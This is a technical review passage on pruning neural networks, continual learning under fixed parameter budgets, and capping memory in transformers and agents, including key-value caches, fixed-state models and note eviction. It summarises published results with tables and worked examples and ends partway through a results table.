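Pruning can damage a model's knowledge at much lower levels if engineers remove whole rows and columns instead of scattered weights. This structured pruning makes the network smaller and faster on ordinary hardware. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for SliceGPT, an existing structured method, on Phi-3 Medium. At 30% pruning, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 76.1% to 53.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost 44% of its margin over chance. Its score on a test of physical common sense fell by only about 7 points. At 20% pruning on another model, Mistral Nemo, the paper's own method had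 an average score of 62.9%, against 62.3% for SliceGPT, but the two tied on MMLU.

The safe level of sparsity also depends heavily on the model. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Wanda with a method that estimates how much each part of the network contributes to its answers. At 50% sparsity, perplexity on a Mistral model was 9.8 with Wanda and 10.5 with the new method. On Llama-3, it was 55.6 with Wanda and 428.2 with the new method. The paper attributes the new method's collapse to giving each layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) a single average importance, so that pruning removed essential weights along with less important ones. That doesn't explain why Wanda also did much worse on Llama-3 than on Mistral.

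Retraining restored the small digit reader, but how far it restores reasoning in language models is much less clear. *Hidden in Plain Sight* leaves recovery training to future work. Engineers do combine pruning with retraining. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model compressed by structured pruning and distillation, in which the smaller model is trained to imitate the larger one. Good scores after this process would show that a model of the smaller size can have the ability, but not that the ability survived pruning, since distillation may have taught it again.

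### Three methods modelled on the brain

Several recent methods are described as inspired by synaptic pruning. A fair test is whether they outperform a simple rule, such as removing the weights with the smallest magnitude, when both produce a network of the same size.

Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic Pruning*, imitate the brain's gradual loss of weak connections during development. They propose their method as a replacement for dropout, a common technique that switches off random units at each training step so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. The method trains normally for two epochs (passes through the data), then permanently removes the smallest 30% of the weights and raises the share removed to 70% by the end of 20 epochs. It ranks weights only by magnitude, although Vos and colleagues call it activity-dependent.

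The schedule is also a poor match for the brain. Halfway between the second epoch and the last, sparsity has risen only from 30% to 35%, and most of the remaining pruning comes near the end. Navlakha and colleagues found that the mouse cortex loses synapses fastest at the beginning.

Vos and colleagues tested the method on four forecasting tasks with three kinds of network. These are the average errors for PatchTST, a transformer for predicting time series. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant of dropout that also switches units off while the network makes predictions.

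| Data | No regularisation | Dropout | Monte Carlo dropout | Synaptic pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | 0.371 | 0.774 | 0.462 | 0.369 |
| One S&P 500 share | 0.395 | 0.331 | 0.592 | 0.312 |
| Air quality | 17.70 | 23.50 | 16.50 | 16.87 |
| Household electricity | 0.110 | 0.311 | 0.132 | 0.106 |

For Bitcoin, pruning lowers the error by only 0.5% compared with no regularisation. Its error is 52% below dropout's, but only because dropout more than doubled the error. A simpler recurrent network did about 20% better on Bitcoin with pruning than without regularisation, but its error on the S&P 500 share was the same to four decimal places either way. Pruning had little effect in preliminary trials on image networks. The experiments didn't compare this way of pruning with another pruned network or a small dense one, so they don't show that it beats a plain baseline of equal size.

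Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, take the biological constraint more seriously. Their rule, noise-prune, scores a connection using only its weight and the activity of the two neurons it joins. It applies to recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another. The researchers add random noise to the activity and watch how the neurons fluctuate. A positive connection of weight w between neurons i and j survives with probability

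p = K × w × Var(x(i) − x(j)),

where x is a neuron's activity, Var is the variance, and K sets the overall sparsity. If two neurons fluctuate almost identically, they probably influence each other through other routes as well, so the direct connection is likely to be redundant. A connection that survives has its weight divided by p, which keeps its average over many random prunings the same.

Suppose K is 0.5 and two connections both have weight 0.4. The first joins neurons that fluctuate closely together, so the variance of their difference is only 0.2, and the connection's probability of surviving, p, is 0.04. For the second, the variance is 1.8 and p is 0.36. The first connection is redundant and will probably be removed, but if it survives, its weight rises from 0.4 to 10.

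Senthil and Chaudhuri trained 24 networks of 512 neurons on eight tasks that required short-term memory, timing or sequences. They removed between 10% and 80% of the recurrent connections at once, without retraining, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. On average across these levels, the networks kept 86% of their accuracy with noise-prune, 69% with magnitude pruning and 9% with random pruning. They kept 80% with a version of Optimal Brain Surgeon, although it calculated its curvatures only once and might have done better with repeated rounds.

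Noise-prune beat the plain baseline at equal sparsity, but most of the gain did not come from the brain-like score. When Senthil and Chaudhuri set the survival probabilities by magnitude and strengthened the survivors in the same way, the difference shrank to 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Limiting the strengthening to a factor of 3.7 improved noise-prune and widened its lead over an equally tuned magnitude version to 2.7 points, on all eight tasks.

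The score depends heavily on how the remaining connections are strengthened. Multiplying all of a neuron's remaining inputs by one common factor, much as in the model by Chechik and colleagues, lowered the score of magnitude pruning from 69% to about 35%. In that model, though, the neuron rescales its inputs after each of many small losses, whereas here it rescaled them once, after a single large loss.

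The biological parallel for noise-prune's selection rule is weak. The rule tends to remove connections between neurons that are active together, while in the developing visual system such connections usually grow stronger. Senthil and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their rule is a possible analogy and not an established mechanism of synapse elimination.

*Fine-Pruning* (Bingham, Zonouz and Aran, 2026) applies "use it or lose it" to neural networks. The method runs one user's unlabelled data through a general model and deletes the parts that the data activates least. In the main experiment, each "user" was a pair of image classes, and the model was ResNet50, which had been trained to distinguish 1,000 classes. In the best case, accuracy rose by 67.2 percentage points at 65% sparsity, compared with 55.2 points for ordinary retraining with labels.

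A gain of 67 points is possible only if the model started at 33% or lower, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The original network must therefore have been choosing many of the other 998 classes. Pruning the parts of the network those classes rely on could raise accuracy mainly by ruling them out, so a fair comparison would include the unpruned network restricted to the two relevant classes. The benefit also shrinks as the user's data covers more classes.

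The two rival pruning methods in the comparison each lost about 3 points, but they ran at 77% and 81% sparsity and were not designed to personalise a model. Bingham and colleagues report that Fine-Pruning's accuracy falls steeply beyond about 70% sparsity. The comparison includes no magnitude pruning at 65%, so it is unclear whether the activity-based score is any better than magnitude alone. Bingham and colleagues also consider it significant that the best results came at around 70% sparsity, close to figures for the brain. But the monkey data alone range from 17% to 80% depending on the region, so almost any level of sparsity would match some part of the brain.

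### What a synapse cannot measure

Engineers usually prune a network after it has finished learning, when they can measure its error on the task. Optimal Brain Damage needs that error to calculate its curvatures. Wanda and SparseGPT score weights without it, but engineers still test the pruned model and can restore a saved copy if the result is poor.

A synapse can use only local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins and chemicals released nearby. It cannot measure how well the animal performs a task, or compare its strength with that of every other synapse in the brain, as Vos and colleagues' global ranking does. In a recurrent circuit, a connection's importance also depends on loops through many other neurons, and it changes as the animal learns. Noise-prune deals with part of this problem but still needs the global constant K to set how many connections survive. Senthil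 and Chaudhuri leave open how a brain would regulate that number.

Wanda comes closer to meeting these constraints than some of the methods described as biologically inspired. It scores each connection using only its weight and the activity of its input, and compares it only with other connections onto the same neuron. Sun and colleagues chose this approach because it needed little computation and worked well, and they made no reference to synapses. A biological label therefore doesn't reliably indicate how a pruning method works or whether it will outperform a simpler one.

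### Growth after pruning

Pruning does not prevent a network from growing again. Le Cun and colleagues define deletion as setting a parameter to zero and freezing it there, but they also mention a variant that lets deleted parameters adapt again. Some continual-learning methods prune to free weights for the next task. Princeton Engineering's *‘Grow-and-prune’ AI mimics brain development, slashes energy use* describes NeST, a tool that starts with a few neurons, adds more until the network reaches a set level of performance, and only then prunes.

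A network that loses half its parameters to pruning and then grows 10% a month will return to its original size in a little over seven months, unless someone prunes it again or caps its size.

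## Reusing a fixed set of parameters in continual learning

A network that learns one task after another tends to overwrite the weights that earlier tasks depend on. The surest way to prevent this catastrophic forgetting is to give every task its own weights, but then the network grows with each new task. Other methods keep the number of weights fixed and control which of them each task may change, but they eventually run short of weights for new tasks.

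### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, described the best-known growing design. It begins as an ordinary network, called a column, that learns the first task. When the second task arrives, the method freezes that column and adds another with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it in its own column and in every earlier one. For layer i of column k, the output is

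h(i, k) = f(W × h(i−1, k) + the sum of U(j) × h(i−1, j) over all earlier columns j),

where W holds the new column's own weights, U(j) holds the weights on its connections from column j, and f sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts only W and U. No signal passes from a new column back to an old one, so performance on the old tasks cannot change.

Ten tasks require ten columns, with connections between 45 pairs of columns. In the basic design, connecting two columns takes about as many weights as one column contains, so the network grows to roughly 55 times its original size. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe the parameter count as growing with the square of the number of tasks.

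Rusu and colleagues tested the design on video games, comparing its average score during training with that of a new network trained only on the target game. On Atari games, the design averaged 132% of that baseline with two columns and 141% with four, while a single network that continued training from an earlier game reached 133%. The old columns therefore helped with new games about as much as ordinary retraining did, and the main advantage was that the network kept its old skills. The researchers also found that each new column used only a fraction of the capacity it added, and that this fraction shrank as columns accumulated. They suggested pruning as one remedy.

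Distillation is another way to reuse a fixed set of parameters. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a system in which an active column learns each new task, then distills what it has learned into a shared network. This avoids keeping a column per task, but the shared network's weights keep changing, so its older skills need some other protection.

### Packing several tasks into one network

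Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, gave later tasks the weights that pruning had freed. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the first task.
2. Set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, usually the lowest 50% or 75%.
3. Retrain the surviving weights briefly on the same task to recover accuracy, then freeze them permanently.
4. Train the freed weights on the next task. The frozen weights still take part in the calculation, so the new task can use the features they detect.
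5. Prune only the weights that the new task has just trained, retrain its survivors, freeze them and move on.

The system also stores a mask that records which task first used each weight. To perform the second task, it switches off every weight first used by a later task. This restores the network exactly as it was when training on the second task finished, so later learning can't reduce accuracy on that task.

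Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, and taught it to identify bird species, car models and flower types. They compared PackNet with Learning without Forgetting, which lets old weights change but trains the network to keep giving its old answers. The table shows percentage error, averaged over different orders of the three new tasks.

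| Task | New output layer only | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4 | 39.2 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 36.8 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 22.6 |
| Cars | 56.4 | 23.0 | 18.1 | 14.0 |
| Flowers | 20.5 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 8.7 |

PackNet's accuracy was within about four percentage points of that of separate networks on every task. It needed 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for the four separate networks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point, entirely because of the initial pruning.

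The total size is not strictly fixed, because every task adds an output layer and the mask needs enough bits per weight to identify a task. Four tasks require two bits, which increases the size of a network with 32-bit weights by a sixteenth. PackNet also needs to be given the identity of the current task, and it can't perform several tasks in a single pass because each one uses a different mask.

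The more serious limit is the supply of free weights. VGG-16 had about 134 million in the layers that Mallya and Lazebnik pruned. ImageNet kept half of them, leaving 67 million. The next task kept a quarter of those, about 17 million, and left 50 million. The one after that kept about 13 million and left some 37 million. In general, if each task keeps a share r of whatever is free, then after k tasks the free share of the network is

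(1 − r)^k.

If each task keeps half of the weights still free, five tasks leave (1/2)^5 = 1/32 of the weights free, or about 4.2 million of the 134 million. The fifth task also keeps about 4.2 million, compared with 67 million for the first.

This does reduce accuracy on later tasks. The error on cars was 16.0% when they were the first task added after ImageNet, 18.3% when they were second and 19.9% when they were third. Mallya and Lazebnik advise adding the hardest or least related task first, which is possible only if the tasks are known in advance.

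The free weights can last much longer when tasks are related. When the researchers cut a new task's share to 10% of the free weights, or 5% of the whole network, the error rose only from 24.1% to 24.7% on birds and from 15.8% to 17.8% on cars. If each new task took 10% of the weights still free, ten added tasks would leave 17% of the network free. But all of these tasks involve recognising objects in photographs, so they could reuse much of what the network had learned from ImageNet. A task with little in common with the earlier ones would probably need a larger share.

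### Accepting a little forgetting

*Continual Learning via Neural Pruning* (Golkar, Kagan and Cho, 2019) frees whole neurons instead of single weights. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights encourages the network to solve the task with few neurons. The method measures each neuron's average activity and treats neurons below a threshold as inactive. It sets to zero all weights from inactive neurons to active ones, so whatever the inactive neurons later learn can't affect the part of the network that performs the old task. The inactive neurons can still receive signals from that part, so a new task can build on old features.

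Raising the threshold frees more neurons but lowers accuracy. Golkar and colleagues manage this trade-off with what they call graceful forgetting. They find the best accuracy any version of the network achieves on held-out examples, choose a margin between 0.05% and 2%, and keep the sparsest version within that margin of the best. Suppose the best version is 95% accurate and uses 40% of the neurons, another is 94.2% accurate and uses 25%, and a third is 92% accurate and uses 10%. With a margin of one percentage point, they would keep the version that uses 25%.

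The task loses this accuracy once, before the next task begins, and later training can't lower its accuracy further. Methods that only discourage change don't guarantee this. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to old tasks, but training on a new task can still change them if the improvement on that task outweighs the penalty. Penalties on size have the same weakness.

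A wider margin only delays the point at which the neurons run out. Once none are free, the network can learn a new task only by training an output layer on top of the frozen features. As a rough indication of the loss of accuracy, VGG-16 with only a new output layer misidentified 56.4% of cars, against 14.0% for a separate network. A network filled by several varied tasks might do better, because it would have a wider range of features than ImageNet training alone provides.

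### Moving connections at constant sparsity

PackNet and the method of Golkar and colleagues permanently assign weights to each task. Dynamic sparse training also holds the number of connections constant, but it moves them throughout training.

Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), an early method from 2018, starts with a random sparse network, regularly removes the weights closest to zero and adds the same number of connections in random places. RigL, introduced by Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) in *Rigging the Lottery*, chooses which connections to add by calculating how steeply the loss would change if each missing connection's weight moved away from zero. It adds those with the steepest slopes. The new connections start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's output.

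A layer with a million possible connections at 90% sparsity always has 100,000 connections. With Evci and colleagues' settings, RigL updates the layer every 100 training steps, replacing up to 30,000 connections at first and 15,000 at the midpoint of the schedule. The updates stop about three quarters of the way through training, when the number of replacements reaches zero.

They tested RigL on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, which is 76.8% accurate with all its connections. This table shows training compute relative to that of the full network.

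| Method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Training cost | Accuracy at 90% sparsity | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 70.6% | 0.23 | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| Small dense network of equal size | 72.1% | 0.20 | 68.9% | 0.12 |
| SET | 72.9% | 0.23 | 69.6% | 0.10 |
| RigL | 74.6% | 0.23 | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| Gradual pruning of the full network | 75.6% | 0.56 | 73.9% | 0.51 |
| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6% | 1.14 | 75.7% | 0.52 |

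At 90% sparsity, the longer RigL run used almost the same training compute as gradual pruning and was 1.8 points more accurate. The case for RigL is weaker at 80%, where pruning with one and a half times the usual training reached 76.5% with a relative training compute of 0.84. The comparison with fixed random connections is more informative because both networks have the same number of connections throughout. At 90% sparsity, the RigL network, which can move its connections, is more than six points more accurate.

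RigL keeps exactly the same number of connections, because it removes one for each one it adds. But these experiments used a single unchanging dataset, and neither SET nor RigL checks whether a connection matters to an earlier task. To learn a sequence of tasks, both would need added protection against forgetting.

### When the budget is full

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning* (2023) reports the usual argument for growing networks, which is that a fixed number of parameters can't absorb new tasks indefinitely without losing old ones. The worst-case memory bound for continual learning supports this when tasks have little in common. Once a network is full, its designer can refuse new tasks, accept that it will learn them poorly on top of frozen features, or let them overwrite earlier learning. A designer who rules out all three has to let the network grow.

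Few methods include a way to choose what to keep. PathNet (2017) searches a fixed pool of modules for a good route for each task, then freezes the modules on that route and lets later tasks reuse them. Meinert and colleagues point out that its tests don't show what should happen when the pool fills up. They also describe a more recent network that returns surplus neurons to a fixed pool after each task but keeps those already committed to old tasks frozen. They found no method that decides from its own experience what to keep and what to release as it approaches its limits.

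Part of the reason is that experiments seldom force the choice. A large network may complete a short series of tasks without using all its capacity, so the results reveal little about how it would perform when capacity is scarce. Meinert and colleagues want tests that limit stored data, parameters and computation tightly enough to make reuse or deletion necessary. They would not count every loss of information as a failure, since discarding material of little value is a sensible way to stay within those limits.

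Freezing also makes it hard to correct what a network has learned. If the car dataset contained mislabelled pictures, PackNet would preserve the resulting mistakes along with the rest of the task. Fixing them would mean unfreezing weights that later tasks rely on.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can become worse at learning even if none of its weights are frozen. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this by training a network on thousands of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network was trained on one pair and tested on new pictures of the same pair before it moved on to the next. It classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear classifier,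 which has no hidden layers.

This is different from forgetting, because the tests covered only what the network had just been taught. In another experiment, researchers taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, adding five classes at a time and continuing to train on all the earlier ones. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch. Many of its units had become almost permanently inactive.

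Plasticity can also disappear when the task never changes. Dohare and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of little-used units to random values at each training step. It eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and worked best on the ImageNet pairs. An ordinary penalty on large weights also helped, and kept the network improving on the ImageNet pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. In the walking task, though, the two methods worked best together. The penalty alone made the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking, and resetting units alone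 was very sensitive to its settings.

Continual backpropagation and dynamic sparse training both replace parts of a network without making it larger. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) points out that continual backpropagation replaces whole units, while dynamic sparse training replaces connections.

The remedy does not protect old skills. Meinert and colleagues note that its rule for choosing which units to reset isn't explicitly designed to preserve abilities that current training doesn't exercise. A unit needed only for cats and houses may look useless a thousand tasks later, and so be reset. A network of fixed size can therefore keep learning for thousands of tasks if it doesn't have to remember them all.

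### What a larger model gains

Adding parameters seems the obvious remedy for a network that has filled up or stopped learning. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, tested what a language model gains from them. Lok started with a 12-layer model of 253 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text, and added 36 layers, bringing it to 857 million parameters. Each new layer had a gate, a single number that multiplied the layer's contribution. All the gates started at zero, so the larger model initially gave exactly the same output as the smaller one.

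Lok measured capacity more narrowly than either of the earlier definitions, as the number of independent ways small changes to the parameters can alter the model's output. At the moment of growth, the 604 million new parameters added exactly 36 such ways. Changing the weights behind a closed gate has no effect on the output, so only the gates count at first. The other new weights begin to count once training opens the gates.

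Lok then froze the original parameters and trained the new layers on books and afterwards on computer code. All 36 directions remained, but the model lost the skills it had learned earlier. Training on books raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 25.9 to about 92, and training on code raised its perplexity on books from 28 to 481. The model still had the added capacity but used it differently, and the directions it used for code were almost unrelated to those it had used for books.

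Adding parameters does not by itself protect old skills. Freezing the old parameters did not preserve the old skill, because all text had to pass through the new layers to reach the output. Progressive networks and PackNet avoid this problem by keeping a separate path through the network for each task.

Lok's count is a weaker measure of how much a model can learn, because it included one direction per gate and so could not have exceeded 36, however much the new layers had learned. All the grown models also came from a single original model. Lok does not establish whether a higher count leads to better performance.

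New units may also learn slowly at first. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) compared networks that grew by activating dormant neurons with networks that shrank by pruning. On CIFAR-100, the new neurons were soon about as active as the established ones, but they received a much weaker gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. They affected the output before training had done much to make them useful.

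Despite this handicap, the growing network reached 54.3% accuracy at half of full size, against 50.2% for the pruned network and 49.7% for one that had kept all its units. When Lillo and Cheney retrained the grown and pruned designs from scratch, the two were indistinguishable, so growth had not produced a better set of neurons.

The drawback appeared when Lillo and Cheney made a different kind of network adapt to shuffled labels, so that pictures of one class carried the name of another. Each network had 2,400 training steps to adjust. When only the final layers had grown or shrunk, all the networks ended near 51% accuracy, and the grown one got there fastest. When the changes extended throughout the network, the grown version reached only 41.9%, compared with 46.2% for the pruned version and 51.3% for the full-size one. Pruning was generally more reliable in tests where the data kept changing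 quickly, while growth worked best when new neurons had time to settle before the next change.

In *SoftModel*, Xie (2026) argues against fixing a network's size, because a designer who chooses it to suit the first data unknowingly limits what the network can learn later. Xie instead lets a working copy grow within a budget and replaces the version in use only if the copy scores higher on recent data kept out of training. With equal numbers of parameters, this system matched or beat elastic weight consolidation on both learning and retention in three of four continual-learning tasks. Xie also reports that several predictions about the value of growth either failed or remained unsettled because the tests did not strain capacity enough.

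Xie's test for accepting a new version resembles the Two-Gate rule for self-modifying agents, but it lacks that rule's margin for chance and its fixed cap on expressive capacity. Any higher score passes, so some growth could be accepted by chance. The operator can also adjust the budgets, so they limit the model's size only as long as the operator does not raise them.

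## Limiting what a running system remembers

A running system's cache and notes can keep growing even when its network's parameters are fixed. An engineer can easily cap either one. How much the cap hurts performance depends on what the system discards and whether it can recover that material.

### A classifier that forgets its oldest examples

Researchers met this problem long before language models, in classifiers that store examples and compare each new input with them. A kernel perceptron answers "yes" or "no" according to the sign of

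f(x) = the sum of y(i) × K(x(i), x) over all stored examples i,

where y(i) is the label of a stored example (+1 or −1) and K, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The learner stores an example every time it makes a mistake. On noisy data the mistakes never stop, so the store keeps growing and each prediction takes longer than the last.

In return, the perceptron comes with a guarantee. For any fixed rule g, even one chosen with the whole sequence of examples in view,

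number of mistakes ≤ ‖g‖² + 2 × (total loss of g).

The loss on an example is zero if g gets it right by a clear margin. The norm ‖g‖ reflects how much weight g puts on examples. If g gives a weight of 1 to each of k examples that have nothing in common, ‖g‖² equals k.

Dekel, Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2005), in *The Forgetron*, presented what they believed was the first such learner with both a strict limit on stored examples and a guarantee of this kind. After a mistake, the Forgetron adds the new example and multiplies every weight by a factor no greater than 1. If it then stores more than B examples, it deletes the oldest, which does little harm because that example's weight has been shrunk the most times. The factor must be chosen carefully, because too much shrinking weakens the whole rule. Deleting the oldest example without any shrinking would be simpler, but Dekel and colleagues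 could not prove a guarantee for that method.

The budget has a cost that no learner of this type can avoid. Suppose it can store three examples, and there are four possible inputs with nothing in common, all labelled "yes". At least one input is always missing from the store. If the next input is always a missing one, and the learner answers "no" when it has nothing to go on, it is wrong every time. A rule that stores all four is never wrong. A budgeted learner therefore can't compete with every rule, and the Forgetron's guarantee covers only rules with a norm of at most

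¼ × √((B + 1) / log(B + 1)).

With a budget of 1,000 examples and natural logarithms, the largest norm the guarantee covers is about 3, so ‖g‖² can be at most about 9. A rule that puts full weight on nine unrelated examples already reaches this limit, although the learner stores 1,000. With a budget of 10,000, the limit rises to 68 such examples. Real inputs often resemble one another, so a rule with a small norm can still classify many of them.

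Later methods reduced this disadvantage in different ways. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's randomised learner competes with rules whose norm is of order √(B + 1), close to the theoretical limit, but its guarantee applies only to the average number of mistakes. *The projectron* (Orabona, Keshet and Caputo, 2008) replaced deletion with projection, which approximates an example by a combination of those already stored.

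### The key-value cache

A transformer writes one token at a time. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value contains the information it passes on. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches. The earlier keys and values don't change, so the software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recalculating them at every step.

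Consider a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (each head has its own keys and values), 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. Every token adds

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. If the model has 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, its weights take up 16 gigabytes. The cache outgrows them at about 122,000 tokens, and a million tokens would need 131 gigabytes. Separate conversations generally need separate caches, so 100 conversations of 10,000 tokens each would take up just as much.

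A developer can cap the cache by setting a maximum context length. Once a conversation reaches that length, the system has to reject further text or lose some of what it has already processed.

### The trade-off between size and error

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, argue that shrinking a cache, shortening a prompt and summarising an agent's notes are all the same problem. They state it in the terms of rate-distortion theory, which studies how much accuracy must be given up to store something in fewer bits. The system has to reduce everything it has read to a memory Z, and later answer a question from Z. The aim is to

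minimise the expected error of the answers, subject to size(Z) ≤ B.

If h is the number of bits of uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and A is the number of possible answers, then

probability of error ≥ (h − B − 1) / log₂ A.

Suppose a system must reproduce an access token made of 128 random bits but has kept only 63 bits of memory. Its probability of error is at least (128 − 63 − 1)/128, or 50%. This bound holds for any kind of memory, including a cache, a summary or a file of notes. A question with only two possible answers needs just one bit, so some tasks can still be done after heavy compression.

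The formula is much less informative when the system has to choose what to keep before it receives the question. Suppose it has received 1,000 such access tokens and will need one of them. If the question is available in advance, the system can store only that token, which takes 128 bits. Otherwise it must store all 1,000, which takes 128,000 bits. The formula depends only on the answer to a single question, so it allows perfect accuracy with 128 bits in both cases. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate the extra memory needed when the question is unknown as the entropy of the question, which here is about 10 bits. The actual difference is 127,872 bits, so their estimate can be far too low.

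This gap explains much of what goes wrong when systems cut their memory. A system can avoid the gap by keeping the original material and fetching the relevant part once it receives the question, but then its total storage keeps growing.

### Cutting down the cache

Token eviction permanently deletes the cache entries of some tokens. StreamingLLM, a simple version, keeps about four tokens from the start of the text and a window of the most recent ones. The opening tokens matter because a layer's attention weights must add up to 1, and trained models put the surplus on those tokens regardless of their content. If it kept 4,096 tokens in total, the cache in the example above would never exceed 537 megabytes, but the model would lose everything between the opening tokens and the recent window.

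Other methods try to identify the tokens that matter. H2O keeps recent tokens along with those that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. SnapKV works well if the prompt ends with the user's question, but less well if the question comes later.

Colaco and Lahjouji tested six eviction rules, including random deletion, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They hid a key and its value in 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of ordinary text and asked the model for the value. With the full cache, the model always answered correctly. With less than about a quarter of the cache, every rule scored at or near zero. Accuracy fell fastest with random deletion, but it was only modestly worse than the other rules.

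They interpret the collapse as the point where the budget falls below the information the task requires. But a quarter of a 2,000-token cache can still hold the entries for 500 tokens, and the hidden item takes up only a few. The answer would have fit, so the rules failed because they kept the wrong entries. The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to choose in advance which entries to keep than of a limit on what a small cache can hold.

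The choice of test can hide these losses. According to Colaco and Lahjouji's survey, methods that look nearly lossless on summaries and single hidden facts do much worse when the model has to retrieve exact details, combine several facts or reason at length. They also cite NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no wording with the hidden fact. Models do far worse on it than on ordinary hidden-fact tests, where they can look for matching words.

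Compression keeps an entry for every token but makes each one smaller. Storing the example model's cache at 4 bits per number, instead of 16, would cut it to 32,768 bytes per token, so it would outgrow the weights at about 488,000 tokens instead of 122,000. The cache grows more slowly but still has no upper limit. Some methods go as low as 2 bits and lose little accuracy. DeepSeek-V2, a large language model, changes the design more thoroughly. It caches one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it, which the model has to learn to do during training.

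More extreme methods condense a long passage into a few learned vectors, often called gist tokens. Colaco and Lahjouji describe a study in which gist tokens worked almost as well as the full text for answering questions about documents, but failed systematically at exact recall. On long inputs, averaging the stored numbers often worked about as well as using the trained compressor.

Quest keeps the whole cache, divides it into pages, and reads only the pages it estimates matter for the current token. It loses very little accuracy because it can choose again at every step. This saves time but doesn't limit how much memory the cache uses.

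### Models with a fixed state

Recurrent models avoid a growing cache by updating a state of fixed size with each token. In Mamba, for example, the current input determines how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. DeltaNet treats its state as a table of keys and values. When a key comes up again, the model overwrites the old value instead of adding the new one to it.

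A model with a fixed-size state can copy only a limited amount of text because, like the one-byte learner described earlier, it can't distinguish more texts than it has possible states. A random token from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 11 bits, so a model with a state of 1 million bits can't reliably copy more than about 91,000 such tokens. A trained model may copy far fewer. A cache capped at a fixed size has the same kind of limit, but an uncapped cache grows with every token.

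Colaco and Lahjouji discuss two theoretical results that make the comparison more precise. Haris and Onak proved that any algorithm that reproduces attention exactly needs memory proportional to the length of the text multiplied by the size of each key. Wen and colleagues proved that models with a fixed-size state can't solve certain recall tasks that attention can solve, even if they write out intermediate reasoning. Adding a single attention layer or letting the model look things up in an outside store closes the gap, but either change brings back a memory that can grow.

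A fixed-size state can still be very effective when a task needs little information. The Recurrent Memory Transformer reads a text in segments and passes a small set of memory tokens from each segment to the next. In 11 million tokens of text, it found hidden facts that models with full attention missed. Training had taught it what kind of fact to look for, so it could discard nearly everything else.

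Many recent designs combine the two approaches. Samba and Griffin use attention only over a recent window, so their memory stays bounded. Jamba mixes Mamba layers with ordinary attention layers, so its cache still grows, but more slowly. If only 4 of the example model's 32 layers used full attention, each token would add 16,384 bytes to the cache instead of 131,072.

### Choosing which notes an agent keeps

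An agent with a limited context or a limited store of notes often has to decide what to drop before it knows what its next task will require.

Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, compared six ways to keep an agent's memory within a budget:

- delete the oldest items
- delete the least recently used items
- delete items by a priority that decays with time
- replace related items with a summary
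- delete items at random
- apply several of these rules in stages

The staged rule did best, with an overall score of about 0.911 in 300 simulated runs. The score combines coherence, completed goals, memory for social facts, privacy and cost. Because a rule can gain points by deleting sensitive material or saving tokens, the score is a poor measure of how much ability the agent kept.

Lia and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning What Not to Forget*, measured task completion. Their method, Learned Relevance Eviction (LRE), estimates the probability that each past step of an agent's work will be needed later. It uses a logistic regression on ten simple features, which fits in a few kilobytes. In training, a step counts as relevant if it introduced an identifier, such as a file path or an access token, that at least three later steps used. LRE then fills the memory budget with the steps that have the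 highest probability per token and keeps their exact wording.

They tested it on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, with a budget of 2,048 tokens for older steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the average size of each task's largest prompt.

| Method | All tasks | Easy (57) | Medium (48) | Hard (63) | Largest prompt (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
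| Full history | 44.0 | 57.9 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 9,230 |
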